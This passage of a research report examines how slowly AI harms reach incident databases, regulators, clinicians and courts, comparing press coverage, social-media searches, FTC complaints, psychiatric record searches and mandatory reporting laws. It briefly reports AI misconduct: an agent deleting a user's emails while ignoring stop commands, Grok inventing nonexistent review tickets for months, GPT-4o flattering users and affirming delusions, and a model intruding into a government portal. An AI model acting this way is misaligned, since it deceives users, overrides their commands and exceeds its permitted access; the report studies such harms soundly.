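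Small monthly counts explain more of the weak correlation. Suppose California averaged ten collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the press covered a random 7% of them with no delay. The expected correlation would still be only about 0.4, because chance would decide whether a given month had no stories or two. The two series also cover different events, since the database's 75 incidents include some outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, which Abraham and colleagues do not regard as autonomous.

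Press coverage also follows individual events rather than the total number of crashes. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its operations. Its collisions in the state's record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. However, the AI Incident Database recorded somewhat more self-driving incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but someone relying on the database would have seen no sign that Cruise's collisions had almost stopped.

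The comparison also gives a rough upper limit on the fraction of collisions that reached the database. The state recorded 793, so even if all 75 press incidents had been among them, the database would have captured less than a tenth. Many of the others may have been scrapes that no newspaper would cover, so the fraction for serious crashes could be much higher.

### Which date an incident gets

Abraham and colleagues could calculate a delay for most of their records. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC Repository into a larger collection, with 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026 after merging duplicates. Only 4,276 of these (48%) included any indication of when the harm began, which is needed to calculate a delay.

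For incidents where the researchers had both the date the harm started and the date a database gave for the incident, the database's date was a median of 117 days later. The gap was five days or less for a quarter of these incidents and 485 days or more for another quarter.

This median is much longer than the 17 days from the self-driving curve, partly because the collection covers so many kinds of harm. A biased hiring system, unlike a crash, can run for years before anyone writes about it. The dating rules also add to the gap. When a source gave only the year a harm began, Allmendinger and colleagues used 1 January of that year, which could lengthen the delay by up to a year. Nobody knows the delays for the 4,725 incidents without a start date. They could be shorter, if reporters covered the event the same day and saw no need to give its date, or longer, if nobody could tell when the harm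 had started.

The choice of date can change a study's findings. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned their investors about a type of AI risk before an incident of that type happened. For the 1,901 incidents with suitable company filings, they used the date the harm started if they knew it and the database's date otherwise. On that basis, companies had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 44.8% of cases.

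The researchers then repeated the analysis using only the databases' dates. Another 106 incidents now counted as disclosed in advance, raising the share to 48.9%, because some companies had published a warning after the harm began but before the incident entered a database. The share of incidents in which a company disclosed the risk only afterwards fell from 5.2% to 3.8%.

The main result was that companies had disclosed the relevant risk before 62% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but before only 1% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The databases' dates gave similar figures, 64% and 2%. An error of a few months in the dates would not erase a gap that large, but it could more easily overturn claims about which event came first, including any claim that incidents fell after a company introduced a safeguard.

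### Annual counts that keep growing

Late additions also change the totals for past years. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, takes its incident count from the AI Incident Database. The 2024 edition reported 123 incidents for 2023. The 2025 edition reported 233 for 2024, an increase of 56.4%, which implies about 149 for 2023. The count for 2023 had apparently grown by 26 incidents, or 21%, in one year.

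The extra incidents could have several causes. Journalists may have uncovered events from 2023 only in 2024 or later, which is a reporting delay in the press. Volunteers may have submitted old articles that the database had missed, which is a reporting delay in the database. Editors may also have split one entry into several, corrected a date, or begun to accept a kind of event they had previously excluded. These editorial changes are not delays, because the information was already available.

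The apparent growth in incidents depends on which explanation is right. If all 26 were late arrivals, the 56.4% rise compares a 2023 count that had an extra twelve months to grow with a 2024 count that did not. Comparing the first published counts, 123 for 2023 and 233 for 2024, gives a rise of 89%. The 2024 count would probably grow too, to about 282 if it followed the same pattern. But if the editors had widened their criteria and applied them to both years, 56.4% would be the fairer figure and the 2024 count might hardly change.

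An analyst with copies of the database from both dates could find out why each incident was added to 2023. The analyst would first check when the incident's earliest article appeared. If it appeared after the first count, the delay was in press coverage. If it appeared before the count but somebody submitted it afterward, the delay was in submission to the database. If the database already had the article at the time of the count, perhaps under another incident, the addition was an editorial change. The chain ladder described earlier should use only the first two kinds of addition, since there is no reason to expect a one-off editorial change to recur.

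The database grew from 962 incidents in March 2025 to about 1,200 by 13 October, the date of the copy that Abraham and colleagues used. Its overall size can't settle the question, because some of the new entries were about events from those seven months and others were about events from years before.

### What reporters find quickly

Mengesha and colleagues place a group of harms between the viral chatbot reply and the unnoticed credit-scoring bias described earlier. These harms reach the databases less reliably than the chatbot reply does. They include algorithmic bias revealed by lawsuits or academic surveys, and terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet for national security reasons.

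The press finds some harms quickly because the victims come to it. Kashmir Hill's *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling*, which The New York Times published on 13 June 2025, was an early investigation of people who had developed delusions while using ChatGPT. One of them, a Manhattan accountant named Eugene Torres, began discussing with ChatGPT in May whether reality was a simulation, at most six weeks before the article appeared. Another, Alexander Taylor, became attached to a character he believed was trapped inside ChatGPT. Police in Florida shot him dead on 25 April, 49 days before the article appeared.

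These delays are far shorter than the 195 days in the Rottenberg case, mainly because attributing the harm to a chatbot took almost no time. Taylor's father already knew about the chatbot when his son died. ChatGPT had told Torres to alert the media, and the newspaper had been receiving messages from other users who believed they had made a momentous discovery.

Known cases make the delay look short because slower cases have yet to surface, and the first cases found in an investigation are likely to be the quickest for the same reason. By 23 November 2025, The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Any crisis that began in the spring took about half a year or more to enter the newspaper's count. A database that made one entry for the article would record all of these crises as a single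 incident dated November.

Public interest may affect what gets recorded even when the harm stays the same. Abraham and colleagues compared recorded deepfake incidents with Google searches for "deepfake". After adjusting for the popularity of deepfake software and the trend over time, they found about 88% more recorded incidents in months when searches were one standard deviation above average. The result was not statistically significant, and the incidents could also have prompted the searches.

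Incident databases can also generate news. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud a "default business model" in a blog post. Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, The Guardian reported that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. An article like that can prompt other reporters to look for cases and volunteers to submit them, which would raise the next count of incidents.

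Allmendinger and colleagues warn that news-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Comparing incident counts, even per user, would therefore tend to favour a small firm in a country with few technology reporters.

### Searching social media instead

When an AI agent deletes someone's files, that person can post a screenshot within minutes, without waiting for a journalist. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tested whether such posts could reveal scheming, meaning an AI system covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what its users or developers want. They argue that existing databases are too slow for emergencies because they can take days, weeks or even months to add a report.

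The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from X (formerly Twitter) that mentioned AI along with signs of trouble and contained an image or a link to a chat. A language model removed 94.6% of them, and a second, stronger model scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 on how convincing their evidence was. They kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those that described the same event, which left 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Their method could merge similar posts up to 60 days apart, whereas the OECD monitor uses a four-day window.

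The AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of these incidents. Few would have interested a newspaper, since most involved lost data or disobeyed instructions rather than injury. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored repeated commands to stop.

The gain in speed is plausible, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues did not measure the time between each event and the first post about it, or between that post and the first news report. Social media also can't shorten the time a user takes to notice that something is wrong. The user whose emails were disappearing could see it happen, but in another of the incidents, xAI's chatbot Grok spent months telling a user about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. That user could post about the deception only after discovering it.

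Researchers could measure how much time the method saves by recording, for a sample of incidents, when each one happened, when a user first posted about it, when a journalist first covered it and when it entered a database. The sample would need to include incidents that first became known through the press, because one drawn only from X would leave out every case in which social media was slower.

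Faster records are also less certain. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the minimum score of 5, which allowed for partial evidence or some doubt about credibility. The model's scores agreed well with those of two human reviewers, but the test used only 52 posts. Some screenshots may be fakes, and some of the behaviour may have been ordinary error. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first filter rose by only 70%. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the rise in incidents could reflect wider use of AI agents or changes in what people post, as well as more frequent scheming.

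Searching social media suits harms that users notice, understand and are willing to make public. Programmers who use X meet all three conditions when an agent deletes their work. A company's employees may have to keep the same event confidential. A teenager who is becoming isolated may not recognise the harm, and someone who has died can't post about it. For the deaths described in the lawsuits, a search would depend on a relative posting after finding the chat log. It could therefore shorten the delay between attribution and publication, but not the months before attribution.

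## Complaints, medical records and official inquiries

People may tell a regulator or a doctor about a delusion they would never post about on social media, so complaints and medical records can describe harms that no journalist or lawyer knows about. Official inquiries usually begin only after many people have complained, but investigators can demand internal documents and work out how many others had the same experience.

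### What users told the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, accepts complaints about almost any company. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* is based on 93 complaints about ChatGPT from roughly the year to August 2025. Some users couldn't cancel a subscription or had fallen for a fake ChatGPT site. Others reported a sick dog or burned skin after following the chatbot's instructions, and several described mental health crises. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The two sets probably overlap.

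Most of the texts in the FTC's *Responsive Complaints* (2025) concern billing, lost data or poor service. One describes a hotel-review scam that merely had "openai" in its web address. Another is a follow-up from someone who had received no confirmation number for an earlier complaint, so there may be more complaints than people complaining.

The complaints can arrive within weeks. Gizmodo printed eight with the month each was filed, and two of them give exact dates for the events. A Pennsylvania user with dangerously high blood pressure said ChatGPT made false promises of help between 3 and 5 April 2025, and a Washington user described a 57-minute session on 11 April. Both complained before the end of the month, at most 27 and 19 days later respectively. A Virginia user wrote after more than 24 hours awake, in fear of assassination.

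These people knew at once that something was wrong and blamed the chatbot. A Florida user came to see months of apparent intimacy as harmful only "eventually", and gave no date from which to measure a delay. We can't tell how long people usually take to complain from two dated complaints by people who noticed immediately.

In March 2025 a mother in Utah told the FTC that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication. She had looked for a phone number for OpenAI and found none. The FTC received her complaint at least ten weeks before The New York Times published its June investigation of similar delusions, but the public could not read it until August, after Gizmodo requested it. The reporting delay was weeks when measured to the FTC complaint and more than four months when measured to press coverage.

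Filing a complaint does not guarantee that someone who can act will notice the harm. The complaints go into Consumer Sentinel, a database that law enforcement agencies share. An FTC spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency uses complaints to direct its investigations but doesn't respond to each one. She did not say whether the agency was using these complaints to investigate any AI service.

Neither news outlet could verify the complaints, partly because the FTC had removed the names. Several people cited as proof that ChatGPT had "admitted" to deceiving or harming them. This is weak evidence, since a chatbot can produce a confession simply because a user presses for one. A bereaved parent who reported a grotesque remark about child abuse had deleted every conversation but still had screenshots.

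The complaints are also a poor basis for estimating how often harm occurs. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so 93 complaints come to one for every 7.5 million users. But the users lived all over the world, and few of them would think of writing to an American regulator about a delusion. Some complaints are also about changes to a product. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from general use in August 2025, one user reported uncontrollable shaking and an inability to eat, and blamed the loss of the model. Counting all complaints together would mix harms attributed to using GPT-4o with harms attributed to losing it.

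In January 2025 three advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Replika, a companion app whose design, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), is deceptive and leads users into unhealthy attachments. That June more than 20 consumer organisations complained about "therapy bots" on Meta AI Studio and Character.AI, according to PYMNTS. Both complaints concern how companies design and sell chatbots, so they can prompt an inquiry without adding any dated injuries to a count.

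Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, founded a support group called the Human Line Project in 2025 after a relative's crisis. By 2026 it had gathered several hundred accounts from people who blamed chatbots for delusions or worse. Accounts of crises before 2025 could reach the group only after a long delay. The accounts come from people who sought help and found the group, so they do not show how common such crises are.

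### Bromide poisoning without a chat log

A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT and then replaced table salt with sodium bromide he bought online. Three months later, he arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which doctors now rarely see. It was better known in the early 20th century, when people took bromide as a sedative.

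The patient's blood tests were abnormal, but according to Psychiatric Times (2025) they did not suggest bromism, or bromide poisoning, until the doctors learned of his long exposure to bromide. Even the correct diagnosis would not have implicated a chatbot. For that, the patient had to recover enough to explain his diet and think to mention where the idea came from.

Doctors described their patient's bromide poisoning in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 5 August 2025. Based on the timing, they thought he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. Those models dominated the service in 2023 and early 2024, so the case probably took a year or more to become public. The exact onset is harder to date because bromide builds up in the body over weeks.

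The doctors never saw the patient's conversation with ChatGPT. Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health* reports that when they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide, with no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the patient's account plausible, but it can't establish what he asked or what answer he got. He might have asked about cleaning products or ignored a warning.

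In another case the doctors did get the chat logs. A 26-year-old woman in California entered a psychiatric hospital believing that she could talk to her dead brother through a chatbot. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, the logs showed that GPT-4o at first told her it could not replace him, then increasingly affirmed her belief that he had left a digital trace. Joseph Pierre, the psychiatrist who led the case report, could date the onset to within hours because, he said, the idea arose during one night of chatbot use, with no precursor.

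The cause was still uncertain. The woman had recently worked a 36-hour shift, was severely sleep-deprived and took prescription stimulants. A neuropsychiatrist not involved in the case thought the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause, but that its replies might have contributed.

Most patients don't bring a log of their chatbot conversations, and doctors may have no reason to ask for one. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who started treatment for a first episode of psychosis. Six weeks later he had improved little, his parents reported that he was increasingly secretive, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. If the medicine had worked well, people might never have looked into how he spent his evenings. Some patients mention that they use a chatbot but not what they tell it. *The Parallel Consultation*,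 a review of patients' chatbot use, describes this gap as missing clinical evidence.

### Searching psychiatric records

Case reports describe patients whom a doctor found interesting enough to write about, and they don't give the total number of patients from which those cases were drawn. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, and two colleagues tried to provide such a total in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*. They searched the records of all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025.

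The search covered 10.7 million clinical notes and used 22 terms: "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variants of each, such as "chatbox" and "ChatGBT". The researchers used ChatGPT to generate the misspellings. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers independently read every note for signs that a chatbot had contributed to the patient's symptoms, for instance by reinforcing a delusion or answering questions about suicide methods. They settled disagreements by discussion.

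The notes on 38 patients were judged compatible with harm. Eleven of these cases mainly involved delusions, six involved suicidality or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. Each of the other categories, including mania and depression, had fewer than five patients. The notes also described 32 patients using chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as for company or to learn about their illness, and 20 using them for practical tasks.

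The 38 cases amount to about 7 per 10,000 patients, but the researchers warn against reading this as an incidence. Staff had not systematically asked patients about chatbots. Only 126 patients, or 0.23%, had a note containing any of the search terms, and far more must have used ChatGPT by the summer of 2025. The search would also have missed a note saying only that a patient talked to "the AI" every night. The figure could also overstate the harm, because nobody knows how ill the 38 would have been without a chatbot.

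OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, omits most of this caution. It describes a study of 54,000 patients that found chatbots can worsen symptoms, and its explanation refers to chatbot use that "directly led" to worsening. It files the whole study under a single date, 23 February 2026, 256 days after the last record the researchers searched. Some of the 38 patients could have come to harm as early as the winter of 2022–23.

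Others had noticed the problem well before the study. Østergaard had been hearing from chatbot users and their relatives since 2023, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. When Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, began studying the phenomenon, no clinical reports of it had been published, so he relied on 20 press accounts. In Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, he said that such accounts began in April 2025 and drew attention to the problem much faster than the scientific process did.

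Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear rise over time in notes that mention potentially harmful chatbot use. The rise could come from more harm, more use or more attentive staff. Østergaard told NR Times that greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise (*AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*). If so, the share of cases that staff recorded grew during the study.

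### A second health system, with a lower rate

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee did a similar search after noticing more patients with delusions involving AI. They searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", discarded patients whose main diagnosis did not include psychosis, and had three people read the remaining notes, according to *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports how many patients the cases came from.

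| | Central Denmark Region | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Records begin | September 2022 | December 2022 |
| Records end | June 2025 | April 2026 |
| Patients | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| What counted as a case | Any potentially harmful chatbot use | Psychosis linked to chatbot use |
| Cases | 38 | 28 |
| Cases per 10,000 patients | 7.0 | 1.3 |

The Danish rate is more than five times the American one, but most of that gap comes from different definitions. Counting only the 11 Danish patients with delusions reduces the Danish rate to 2.0 per 10,000. The remaining difference could easily be due to chance, or to one service treating a larger share of severely ill people.

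The American search turned up 73 patients with psychosis and a relevant mention of AI. Besides the 28 cases, 17 patients had neutral interactions with AI and another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of it. A simple keyword count would have been 2.6 times the number of cases. "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for only 15 of the 28 cases, so a search for that word alone could have missed up to 13.

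The readers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, and rarely that it had set off new ones. When a chatbot amplifies an illness, the AI-related harm begins when the chatbot starts to make the symptoms worse, not when they first appear. A clinical note may not give that date.

Twenty-four of the cases appeared after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. If cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have appeared after that date. The excess is consistent with GPT-4o being more dangerous, but chatbot use and clinicians' interest in it were also growing, and the study's data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

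Clinicians disagree about how many such patients they see. John Torous, a psychiatrist who helped devise the categories the Vanderbilt team used, said in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that emergency departments and outpatient clinics were seeing something "very different" from the worry in the popular press. But Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises New York Times interviews with more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, whose accounts of their patients' chatbot use were mostly negative.

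A Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. The records study found about 12 cases a year across the whole medical centre after GPT-4o's release. She could have seen more than half of them if colleagues refer such patients to her. Otherwise, the notes are missing cases or she used a broader definition. Researchers could ask clinicians to name their cases, then check how many of those patients the search had missed.

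Two planned studies could fill some of these gaps. South London and Maudsley, a mental health trust in England, plans to measure how often anonymised records mention chatbots and to review a set of patients with psychosis, though the results will still depend on what staff wrote down. A project by the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The doctors in the bromide case could not make this comparison, and the project can make it only for patients who still have their logs and agree to share them.

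### Three automated systems that ran for years

Chatbots are too new for anyone to know how long the slowest official findings take. Governments' automated decision systems provide better evidence, because some began operating more than a decade ago and investigators have since reported on them.

| | MiDAS, Michigan | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm begins | October 2013 | 2015 | Mid-2000s, with a risk model from 2013 |
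| Early public warning | Federal lawsuit, April 2015 | Wave of complaints, from December 2016 | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 |
| Major official finding | State review, August 2017 | Royal Commission, July 2023 | Parliamentary committee, December 2020 |
| Scale | About 44,000 wrong fraud findings | About 433,000 people | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims |
| Technology | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | Learned model alongside strict rules and manual checks |

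MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, checked unemployment claims for fraud. If an employer's records seemed to conflict with a claim, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, and failing to answer it could lead to an automatic finding of fraud. The state then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. Many people never saw the questionnaire because it went to an old address or an online account they no longer used. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refund.

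The state eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings made from October 2013 to August 2015. MiDAS made 40,195 of them without any human involvement, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff played some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong.

Michigan's courts also had to decide when the harm began. In Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, the state counted from the notices of fraud and argued that the claimants had sued too late. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the time limit ran from the date the state took their property. The choice of starting date affects the measured length of a delay, and in this case it also determined whether people could bring a claim.

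Robodebt compared people's welfare payments with their tax records. The tax records showed annual income, so the system often divided it evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in half a year of work and claimed benefits in the other half, when she earned nothing. Averaging would assign her A$500 of income every fortnight, including those in which she had correctly reported none, and the system could then issue her a debt notice.

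In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal and kept using the method on other people. Decisions at that level of the tribunal were not public, so other people who received demands could not read his reasoning. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero, which removed the need for a ruling. The government conceded the point that November in a case brought by Deanna Amato. The Royal Commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had raised doubts about the method as early as 2014.

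In the Netherlands, the tax authority demanded that parents repay entire years of childcare benefit, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it also used a model, trained on past applications, to score the risk that a new application was wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model used Dutch citizenship as a factor, and that officials reviewed high-scoring cases without any explanation of the score. But officials also picked out families in manual fraud investigations, and the ruinous repayments came from a strict reading of the law, so a researcher counting harms from AI would have to decide which of these parents to include.

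Dutch appeals failed for a different reason from Australian ones. The highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost, and each loss made the policy look sound. When the parliamentary committee reported, a common estimate was about 26,000 affected parents, well below the number the government has since recognised.

### Why separate appeals hid a common error

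A judge hearing an appeal decides whether one decision was wrong. Suppose an automated system makes 40,000 wrong decisions in two years, 5% of the people affected appeal, and 40 judges share the cases. Each judge sees 25 a year among other cases and may regard them as separate mistakes. The agency could count the reversals across all 40 judges, but it may not want to.

Checking a small random sample would have been a much faster way to detect errors as common as Michigan's. If 85% of the automated findings were wrong, an auditor who checked 20 at random would expect to find about 17 errors, and the chance of finding ten or fewer would be under one in a thousand. A few days of checking in late 2013 could have exposed the problem, which the state did not fully measure until 2017.

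Auditors could detect that a chatbot often gives wrong advice about benefits by checking a random sample of its conversations. This method would be almost useless for detecting a poisoning that follows one conversation in a million, because auditors would have to read millions of conversations and then find out what the users did next. Complaints and medical records, despite their gaps, are still necessary for detecting such rare harms.

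Chatbot harms are also harder to trace than harms from welfare systems. A welfare agency has a list of everyone it accused, with names and amounts, so it can repay them, and the victims receive a letter or lose money. AI companies usually have no such list of the people harmed, and their users may get no such notice. The slowest chatbot harms could therefore take longer to detect than the Dutch and Australian cases did, even though courts and regulators now pay much closer attention to AI than they did in 2013.

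In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies that offer companion chatbots to explain, among other things, how they monitor and reduce harm, particularly to children. It used a power intended for broad studies. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029, when most of the models it covered would probably be obsolete.

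Investigations of particular companies may move faster. New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 as part of a multistate investigation that covers the company's effects on users (PYMNTS, *OpenAI’s Impact on Users Facing State AG Scrutiny*, 2026). In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Investigators with subpoena power may be able to obtain logs that complainants have deleted and doctors have never seen, if the companies still have them.

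Missing logs matter more for chatbots than for systems with fixed rules. Anyone with a Robodebt victim's income records can repeat the averaging years later and get the same wrong result. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and its developer may have withdrawn the model before an inquiry starts. An investigator who questions a newer version would have much the same problem as the doctors in the bromide case, who saw what ChatGPT could produce but could not find out which answer their patient had received.

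## Reports that companies are required to file

Official inquiries often start late because someone must first notice a pattern of harm. Legislators have tried to shorten this delay by requiring AI companies to report serious incidents themselves within a fixed number of days.

### What the AI laws require

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Position in December 2026 |
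|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities | High-risk duties postponed |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 15 days for serious injury; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious security breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since August 2025 |
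| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police if the danger is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | A state office for AI oversight | Starts in January 2027 |

These deadlines are far shorter than the five months bereaved families typically took to sue, but they cover fewer harms than readers might assume from the table.

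Article 73 is meant for systems such as software that screens job applicants or decides who receives benefits. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 73 should therefore produce few reports, if any, before then. Once it applies, it could cover a system like the Dutch childcare model, which learned from past applications, but the fixed rules behind Robodebt and MiDAS might not count as AI under the Act.

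Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The reporting deadlines in days come from the code of practice, which is voluntary. A single death can count as a serious incident, so a suicide linked to a chatbot could qualify. But providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model named in several of the lawsuits, from ChatGPT well before that date.

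California's law has a much higher threshold. Developers must report deaths or injuries caused by the theft of a model's weights or by loss of control of a model, some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The last category covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. If 51 users of one chatbot died by suicide on different days, their deaths would be separate incidents and would not meet the threshold. None of the sixteen death cases described earlier comes near it, including the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which eight people died. New York's law is similarly narrow. Mengesha and colleagues say both state laws apply to only a handful of developers.

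The public will see little of what companies file. California exempts the reports from public-records requests, although from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised annual summary. In the EU, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, reports under the two articles go to different authorities, and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. The reports may therefore not help researchers outside government estimate how often harm occurs.

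According to Mengesha and colleagues, no jurisdiction besides the EU, California and New York had mandated AI-specific incident reporting by May 2026. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count China, where a 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as incident reporting. A duty to report illegal content could reveal what a chatbot wrote, but not necessarily that a user came to harm.

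### When the clock starts

The deadlines in these laws usually run from the day the company becomes aware of a harm, so they don't shorten the months before that. Suppose OpenAI, Google and Character.AI had first heard of each death in the sixteen cases on the day the family sued. The median delay from death to lawsuit was 155 days. If the companies had then taken the full ten days allowed for reporting a death, the regulator would have learned of the deaths after a median of 165 days, ten days later than the court.

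A reporting deadline shortens the delay more when a company finds the harm itself but is slow to report it. OpenAI took 54 days to document its model's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal and another 29 to notify the agency. A 15-day limit on notification would have cut the total from 83 days to 69.

It is also unclear when a company becomes aware of a serious incident. Under Article 73, a provider must report once it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm, and in any case within the fixed limit after it learns of the serious incident. But the Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to the harm, so a company that receives a letter from a parent blaming its chatbot for a child's death may conclude that it has nothing to report if it sincerely believes the chatbot played no part. OpenAI,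 for example, disputes causation in the Raine case. To count such deaths, a regulator would need companies to report credible allegations as well as the cases they accept.

Starting the deadline when a company learns of a harm also gives it a reason not to search its logs, because it has to report every case it finds within days. The EU tries to prevent this by requiring providers to monitor their products after release. But Mengesha and colleagues note that neither Article 72 of the Act nor the code of practice specifies how providers should analyse the data they collect. Two companies could therefore both comply and find very different numbers of harms.

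### Thirty days to report a faulty device

The AI deadlines are too new to have a track record, but American makers of medical devices have long had to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), normally within 30 days of learning of them. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) checked how often manufacturers met that deadline, using 4,432,548 reports received between September 2019 and December 2022.

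| Time from the manufacturer's notification to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports, or 13.6%, were definitely late. A press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, gives a figure of over 1.2 million not submitted on time, but this includes reports with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time. The true share of late reports is therefore between 13.6% and 29%.

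Two-thirds of the reports known to be late took more than 180 days. Such long delays suggest problems at particular companies, because ordinary slowness would put most late reports soon after the deadline, on day 35 or day 50. The concentration of late reports also suggests this. The reports came from 3,028 manufacturers, but according to BMJ Group more than half of the late ones came from three manufacturers and involved 13 devices. Many of the devices with large numbers of late reports, such as infusion pumps and glucose monitors, were important to patient care. The researchers could not establish why the manufacturers were late.

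Because of this clustering, the industry's average delay is a poor estimate of the delay for any one product. Correcting every maker's count by that average would still make the slowest reporters look safer than they are, as with the pooled delay curve discussed earlier.

Reports of more serious outcomes were less often late. The figures work out at 7.4% for deaths, 12.8% for injuries and 14.0% for malfunctions. But among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about the highest-risk class of device were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class. A regulator therefore could not assume that the most dangerous products had the most complete records.

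All these delays start on the date the manufacturer heard about the event, so they leave out any time before that. The manufacturers supplied these dates themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that some may be wrong.

### Tesla's late crash reports

Many cars transmit data after a crash, which can be used to report it. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, ordered carmakers to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on or had been on shortly before. By August 2025 Tesla had reported 2,308 crashes involving driver-assistance software, out of just over 2,600 from all carmakers, according to IMPO's *Tesla Under Investigation After Delays in Reporting Self-Driving Crashes*. Any problem with Tesla's reporting would therefore distort the national record.

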